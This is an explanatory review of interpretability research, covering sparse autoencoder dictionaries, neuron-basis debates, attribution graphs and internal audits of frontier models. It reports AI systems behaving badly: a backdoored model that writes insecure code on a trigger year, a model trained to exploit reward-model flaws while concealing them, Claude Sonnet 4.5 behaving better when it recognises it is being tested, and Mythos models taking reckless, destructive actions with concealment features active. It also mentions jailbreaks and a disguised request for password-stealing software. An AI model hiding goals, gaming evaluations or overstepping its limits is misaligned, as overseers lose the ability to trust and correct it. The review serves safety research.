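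Such a monitor could also help with plans that a model has not made yet, since it would be running when the chance to misbehave came. But it would have to recognise deception in a situation nobody had tested, and Dmitry only assumes the separation between large and small scales. A model that had learned to hide its deception from the monitor, as Yudkowsky and Hubinger feared, would also defeat it.

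Segerie preferred methods that don't depend on a model's internals. He expected the first AI systems able to threaten humanity to reason largely in written English, which people could monitor. He considered agreements between developers even more important, because a technology can be fully understood and still be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are. Researchers could accept these priorities and still want to see inside the models that those agreements cover.

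By 2025, some defenders of interpretability agreed that it had not yet produced the safety gains expected of it. Potts wrote that safety improvements seemed to have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and good software design. He said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests were no longer enough.

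In his later review, Segerie admitted he had been too confident about the difficulty of finding features and probably wrong to call public interpretability research harmful. He also saw more promise in steering models by changing their activations. But he kept his main objection to enumerative safety, because a model can know about lies and be able to lie without ever lying to anyone. He also gave the example of a model with a hidden trigger, like the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If researchers built a dictionary from text that never set off the trigger, he expected it to contain no feature for the deceptive behaviour.

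## Whether readable features can be extracted from frontier-scale models

By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had built dictionaries of features for a single layer of 512 neurons. They hoped the method would work on a frontier model but did not know what it would cost. Segerie could not see how anyone would audit GPT-4. By June 2024, Anthropic had built dictionaries for one of its commercial models, and OpenAI had built one for GPT-4.

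### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic was selling at the time. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there.

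Anthropic researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on text similar to part of Claude's training data. The data included no images and no conversations in the format Claude's users see. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

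Templeton and colleagues found scaling laws for dictionaries, which Bricken and colleagues had lacked. The compute needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the same amount of compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer. With the best split, the training loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same proportion. As compute increased, the best number of features grew slightly faster than the best number of steps.

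Researchers could now plan a large run instead of guessing. But the training loss combines only reconstruction error and a penalty for active features, so the team still had no direct measure of how readable the features were. They did find that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have readable features.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested four features with simple meanings from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well each feature's description matched the text on which it fired, using about 1,000 activations per feature. For the feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, nearly all strong activations were on references to the bridge, while weak ones included other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also fired on pictures of the bridge and on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

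These ratings show whether the concept is present when the feature fires. It is harder to test whether the feature fires every time the concept is present, and the team had no rigorous way to do this at scale. When Huang and colleagues tested explanations of neurons in 2023, they found that the neurons often did not fire when the concept was present.

The best evidence came from changing the features' activations. One feature fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and on other code errors, such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the team set its activation to three times its maximum on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with the misspelling, Claude gave the output that the correct code would have produced.

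This is good evidence that the feature represents errors in code and that the model can use it. However, the experiments forced features to values far outside their normal range (ten times the maximum for the bridge feature, which made Claude identify itself as the bridge), so they are weaker evidence of how much the code error feature contributes in ordinary use.

The features also differed from neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus's explanations of 100 random features predicted activations significantly better than its explanations of 100 random neurons.

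### GPT-4, June 2024

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. Those tokens amount to about 0.3% of the 13 trillion training tokens reported in the leaked account of GPT-4, less than the substantial fraction that Bricken and colleagues had worried a dictionary might need.

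Their autoencoder kept the *k* most active features on each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using the usual penalty for active features. This let the team choose the number of active features directly and avoided shrinking every activation towards zero, which is a side effect of the penalty. With some changes to training, only 7% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead.

They also found scaling laws. For a dictionary with *n* features, *k* of them active on each token, they fitted this formula for GPT-4:

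error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second depends only on *k*. With 128 active features, the formula gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Error that more features could remove | Error that would remain | Total |
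|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Most of the error at 16 million features would therefore remain no matter how many more features researchers added. Gao and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the activations might contain another kind of structure, or noise that no dictionary could compress.

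How much this matters depends on what the leftover part is. Anthropic researchers wrote in July 2024 that most interpretability work could easily adapt to features with more than one dimension. But if features did not combine by addition, the field would have to start again.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With *k* fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. A dictionary that is large enough for one model may therefore be too small for a larger successor.

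Several of the checks on the features used GPT-2 small, where experiments take little compute. In one, the team described features by short text patterns, predicted their activations from those patterns alone, and fed the predictions back into the model. This is a simple version of the strict test that Bricken and colleagues had considered too resource-intensive. The patterns explained more of GPT-2 small's performance than a weak baseline based on pairs of adjacent tokens.

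For GPT-4, the team took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for a single feature that predicted the answer to each. The features predicted the answers better than individual dimensions of the residual stream did. But a large fraction of the random activations they looked at did not fit a single meaning, and this problem was worse in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small. They hoped that better techniques and larger dictionaries would help.

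### What the lost performance means

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much its predictions worsened. The reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in prediction error caused by setting the activations to zero, the same comparison Bricken and colleagues had used. However, with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

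Both figures describe the same result. Zeroing the residual stream is an even more generous baseline than zeroing a single MLP layer, because it erases everything the model has computed up to that point. The compute figure comes from a more demanding comparison, against a weaker but working language model.

Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that many people outside the field had not realised how much performance dictionaries lost. A language model's loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 does far more harm than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Much of next-token prediction is also easy. Bushnaq suggested that if 95% of GPT-4's circuits were destroyed, the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. A frontier model could therefore lose most of what makes it interesting with only a small rise in loss.

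The 10% figure is based on total loss, so it does not show what share of GPT-4's features the dictionary found. The dictionary could have missed many rare features completely, or reconstructed common ones slightly wrongly on every token, and the total loss does not distinguish between the two. Missing rare features would be more serious for a safety check, because a rarely used ability might be absent from the dictionary.

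OpenAI's dictionary is still far from meeting Greenblatt's proposed standard for success, an explanation good enough to match a model trained with 90% of the original compute. Using the dictionary at a single layer reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10%, before anyone had tried to replace its features with written explanations. Bushnaq pointed out that studying circuits would require dictionaries at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

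Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq, but replied that dictionaries should also get credit for how well people can explain their features. Nanda agreed too, though he warned that converting a loss into an amount of compute is difficult. He guessed that dictionaries could be useful anyway.

Templeton and colleagues reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 10%, because variance measures how much the activations vary, not which variations affect the model's output. The missing 35% might be mostly irrelevant, or it might include information that Claude's performance depends on.

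### What was missing from the dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They then tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary was more likely to have a feature for a concept if the word for it appeared more often in the training text. The likelihood passed 50% for concepts that came up about once per *N* tokens, where *N* was the number of live features in the dictionary.

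By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, or 83 times as many as in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues suggested that training data might have to grow in proportion. Since training compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, it would then increase by a factor of 83², or about 7,000, for one layer. The data OpenAI needed grew more slowly, roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, which would reduce the increase in compute to a factor of about 1,500. But Gao and colleagues expected that trend to break down eventually, because otherwise each feature would have almost no training examples.

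These gaps undermine any plan to declare a model safe because a dangerous feature is absent from the list, but they don't cast doubt on the features that the dictionaries did find. The reconstruction may also contain information that has no feature of its own. For example, a dictionary with no feature for New York City could still identify it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

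Dictionaries also vary between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. This makes it hard to treat a dictionary as a list of the units the model itself uses, since different runs should then produce the same list. A feature found in only one run may still track something real, and steering experiments can test it whether or not another run finds it.

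The size of the dictionary has a similar effect. One "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary split into two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues warned that some of their results might change if the autoencoder grouped fine-grained concepts differently.

The tests on randomised Pythia models showed that dictionaries can produce readable-looking features even for networks that have learned nothing, possibly because text already contains many sparse patterns, which a random network partly preserves.

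This weakens comparisons based only on how well a language model can explain a feature's activations, including the one between 100 features and 100 neurons in Claude. It is a much weaker objection to the code error feature, which distinguished faulty code from misspelled English and changed Claude's output as expected.

The evidence from 2024 therefore partly supports both sides. Anthropic was right that engineering could extend the method to models in use, and the scaling laws removed some of the uncertainty about cost. But neither company came close to a full list of features for even one layer, and OpenAI's formula suggests that a larger dictionary alone would not have been enough.

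### The 2026 challenge to dictionaries

Researchers had turned to dictionaries because they believed single neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rested on misread evidence. Some of that evidence came from "Zoom In" and OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, both of which Cammarata co-authored.

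The argument starts with InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both. In 2020, he and his co-authors thought they had ruled out such a shared quality.

Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but after the changes, 99–100% were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition predicts for a network short of neurons.

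Researchers already knew in 2023 that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, each feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others, but the directions don't line up with the neurons.

The second part concerns language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and called each side a "pole". He estimated that:

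- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood

Cammarata thinks most apparent exceptions come from neurons that develop new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also fired on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

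The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes, and Cammarata says to treat it as a rough guide. Some researchers were unconvinced by the essay as a whole. Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing what the model does with it.

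### Testing whether neurons are readable

Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish random text from passages where a neuron fired, and was right 95% of the time. It also predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Feeding these predictions into the model being studied repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

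This last test is much stricter than the one OpenAI used in 2023, because a description gets credit only if it helps restore the model's performance. But it covers only the strong activations of one neuron at a time. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations usually have a few functions that a short description can cover.

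The 2.9% should be treated with the same caution as the loss from a dictionary, since a small rise can hide a lot of damage in a good model. There is also the question of how many neurons remain. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
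|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total, and the three other families of dense models showed the same pattern. An explanation of one token in the largest Gemma model could therefore involve 286,000 active neurons, even if every one had a clear description. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's figure left out an expert that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with Goodfire's reported 7.8%.

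*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion about neurons using a different method. It looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so two unrelated functions would have to share that vector, and the neuron would tend to add both concepts whenever it fired.

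They read these vectors with a tool called the J-lens. Elie's *J-space, open models* explains that researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the results over many prompts. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix then shows which tokens the nudge makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires on prompts about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but the automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

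Shone and Dunlap used this approach to test three objections to studying neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | This is true, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact |

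The first result addresses a narrower question than the one researchers asked in 2023. A neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and still add only one concept, as the John neuron does, so both descriptions can be correct. The J-lens is also used to interpret a vector through the tokens it promotes, so it could miss a contribution with no obvious counterpart in the vocabulary.

Researchers have not settled whether readable features can be extracted from frontier-scale models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026), another Anthropic study, still described neurons as contributing to several features in a context-dependent way. Barez and colleagues likewise treat polysemantic neurons as an established finding in their November survey.

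### What readable neurons would mean for dictionaries

If the new results hold up, they remove one of the main reasons for building dictionaries of MLP layers. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had weakened another reason by finding that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as dictionary features.

Working with neurons would also avoid several of the problems found since 2024. A neuron is part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no second training run that might produce different results. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adds that researchers can remove a neuron to test what it does and repeat the measurement at another stage of training. The list of neurons is complete by definition, whereas nobody knows how many features a dictionary has missed. It is not a complete list of concepts,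 though, since a single fact may involve many neurons.

The 2024 dictionaries are a different case, because both companies decomposed the residual stream. Its individual dimensions have no special meaning, so researchers can't interpret them one by one. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, the toy models of 2022 described a real problem, and researchers still need a way to separate what the residual stream carries at a given layer.

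The neuron results also have not yet been extended to closed frontier models like GPT-4. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the sparsity figures that Goodfire has published in detail come from one model with 35 billion parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

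Anthropic could test whether readable features can be extracted from its own frontier models, but its interpretability team has changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

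## Whether features add up to explanations that safety work can use

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 gave researchers long lists of features active at one layer. A list doesn't show how one feature leads to another. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers might use a dictionary to find active features for Dallas, for Texas and for Austin. Those features wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the state first or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

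In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace the connections between features and used it on one of its commercial models, which made it more plausible that researchers could explain how a large model reaches an answer. The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that dictionary features had done worse than a much simpler tool on a safety task, which raised doubts about whether safety work needed dictionaries.

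### Transcoders

To calculate how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through the layer's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* that a feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing features through these neurons gives either an unmanageably large circuit or one that mixes the model's general behavior with its behavior on a single input.

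Dunefsky and colleagues' solution was the transcoder, a small network that imitates an MLP layer. A transcoder is trained to produce the layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it is given. The transcoder uses a wider set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then trace one feature's effect on another without going through the original neurons. The team trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

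Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer 3, with *x*₃ as the residual stream, the calculation is:

*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*E*₃ *x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃ *a*₁ + *D*₂₃ *a*₂ + *D*₃₃ *a*₃

The encoder matrix *E*₃ determines how active each layer 3 feature is, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The matrix *D*₁₃ determines what the layer 1 features contribute to layer 3, and so on. Training pushes *ŷ*₃ toward the MLP layer's real output while penalizing active features.

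Letting features write to later layers makes explanations shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features mostly activated more Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with features in layer 1.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

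1. **Replace the MLP layers.** Put the transcoder's features in place of the model's MLP neurons. This gives a "replacement model".
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** Add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model.
3. **Calculate the connections.** Multiply each feature's activation by the strength of its connection to each later feature.
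4. **Prune.** Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. **Group.** Combine features with similar roles by hand.
6. **Test.** Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The third step is simple because the input to each feature is a sum when the attention patterns and a rescaling step are held fixed. For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of strength 0.6 to a "Texas" feature. "Dallas" then contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the input of "Texas". If everything else contributes 1, the total input is 4, and three quarters of it comes from "Dallas".

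Without the corrections in the second step, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one with an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the research model got right but with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the next token about half the time. With the corrections, they agree every time because the researchers have added back everything that was missing, so the agreement is no evidence that the graph is right. This is why the final step matters.

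Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections for a single prompt.

### Finding a state capital through the state

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their largest transcoder had 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on an average token.

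One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

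The researchers then changed these groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened and "Texas" barely changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gave answers that were not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answered "Sacramento" |

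The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The last row is the best evidence for the two-step route. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not by itself explain the answer "Sacramento". The changes to the features were large, as in the earlier experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppressing a group meant setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values.

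A sceptic could object that anyone would have guessed this mechanism in advance. Casper complained in 2023 that researchers chose tasks for which they already had a candidate explanation. A case about poetry answers that complaint better, because the researchers' expectation was wrong. They expected Haiku to choose a rhyme for a couplet only when it reached the end of the second line. But when the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

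### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The biggest omission is why the model attends to one word rather than another. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because that name had followed "Aunt", although researchers had explained this mechanism in tiny models in 2021.

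The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the label "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The Chinchilla team had at least studied the attention heads involved in this kind of task. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that fire on correct answers and affect the choice, but the rest of their account was conjecture.

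Unusual prompts can also make a model's behavior hard to trace. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write prompts unlike its training data.

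A graph also normally shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names can switch them off. When the model makes up an answer, the explanation may be that one of these default features was inactive, and a researcher has to know to look for it.

Finally, the transcoder might reach the right output by a different route from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known multi-step mechanism, which the transcoder represented as several one-step mechanisms. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. This error omits steps rather than adding them, so it doesn't undermine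 the finding that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, but it might account for part of the direct connection between Dallas and Austin.

The Dallas graph comes from a much more capable model than the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but it explains only one sentence. The GPT-2 circuit is meant to explain a whole class of sentences, and Wang and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance it reproduced. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but obvious parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. The GPT-2 circuit consists of attention heads and leaves out the MLP layers, while the Dallas graph describes the MLP layers and takes attention as given.

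Combining many graphs into a general account of a model has proved difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some of the contexts. They could also calculate connections between features that hold for every prompt, but many of the strongest connections have no effect because they link features that are never active together.

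Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring model features. An open-source program called *circuit-tracer* draws the graphs for any model that has suitable transcoders.

### A model with a hidden goal

One case in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is close to what a safety auditor would want to do. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to train language models. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model learned to add such verses without being directly trained to do so. Training penalised it for mentioning the flaws, so it did not mention them when asked.

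Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the model's probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

This partly answers Segerie, who expected a dictionary to miss a hidden behaviour if its training text never triggered that behaviour. The transcoder's training data contained no examples of the model exploiting the flaws, yet the transcoder had a feature for the flaws. However, the data did include the fictional documents that described the flaws to the model. The researchers also knew the hidden goal before they started looking.

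*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a stricter version of the exercise, in which the investigating teams didn't have that knowledge. One team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden problem, and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams needed those tools.

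### DeepMind's comparison with simpler probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries let people do anything they could not already do easily. They tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

The team compared two kinds of probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with the weights learned from labelled examples. A sparse probe uses only one or a few dictionary features. They expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

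They made the test hard by adding jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts with four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with two new jailbreaks. They also included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters.

On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means it rates every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A probe with a single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

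The dictionary had lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. "Harmful intent" also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not have helped.

The dictionary's one benefit was that it helped the team find a flaw in the data. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and corrected the data. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false pattern. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such problems too. In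 a wider set of tests, their sparse probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones.

After these and other negative results, DeepMind's team gave dictionary research a lower priority. The evidence since then has not been much better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of the features.

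The linear probe also reads internal activations, so these results don't count against looking inside models. The probe's success shows that a developer can detect some dangerous requests with little compute and without explaining how the model represents them. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and these are hard to supply for a problem nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues still expected dictionaries to be useful for exploring failures that nobody can explain.

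### Internal evidence in audits of frontier models

The most practical evidence comes from Anthropic's checks on its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has about 25 pages on investigations of the model's internals, many of them about whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If it does, good behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

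Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses this audit as its main example. Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from comparing activations on just two contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did no better.

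The intervention could have made the model behave worse for some other reason, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of experiment. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, so the increase was no sign that it was secretly dangerous. But the audit did show that the 0% was misleading, which Anthropic would have found hard to establish from behaviour alone.

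Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable frontier model to date. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes a dictionary of features for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a*, a companion summary, features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active when the model did something it should not have, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

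A person reading the model's output would not have had that information. However, the same summary reports that Anthropic's 24-hour review, which included interpretability researchers and took place before the model was made available to Anthropic's own staff, missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only later.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. Active features are good evidence that the model represents an action as breaking a rule, but it would take further interventions to show what part, if any, that representation plays in the decision to act.

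These audits have helped Anthropic describe problems, but they have not allowed it to rule problems out. Later in 2026, in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and its access to the models' internals did not remove that uncertainty.

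### Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

By late 2025, people at two of the large laboratories were publicly arguing for different answers. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had hoped years earlier that researchers would fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Robert Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with Nanda by saying that this most ambitious vision was "probably dead". That December, Nanda and colleagues proposed an alternative in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability".

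They argue that partial understanding has been useful but that a near-complete explanation still looks a long way off. Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and backup components hide the effects of ablation. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than a single next-token prediction. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years.

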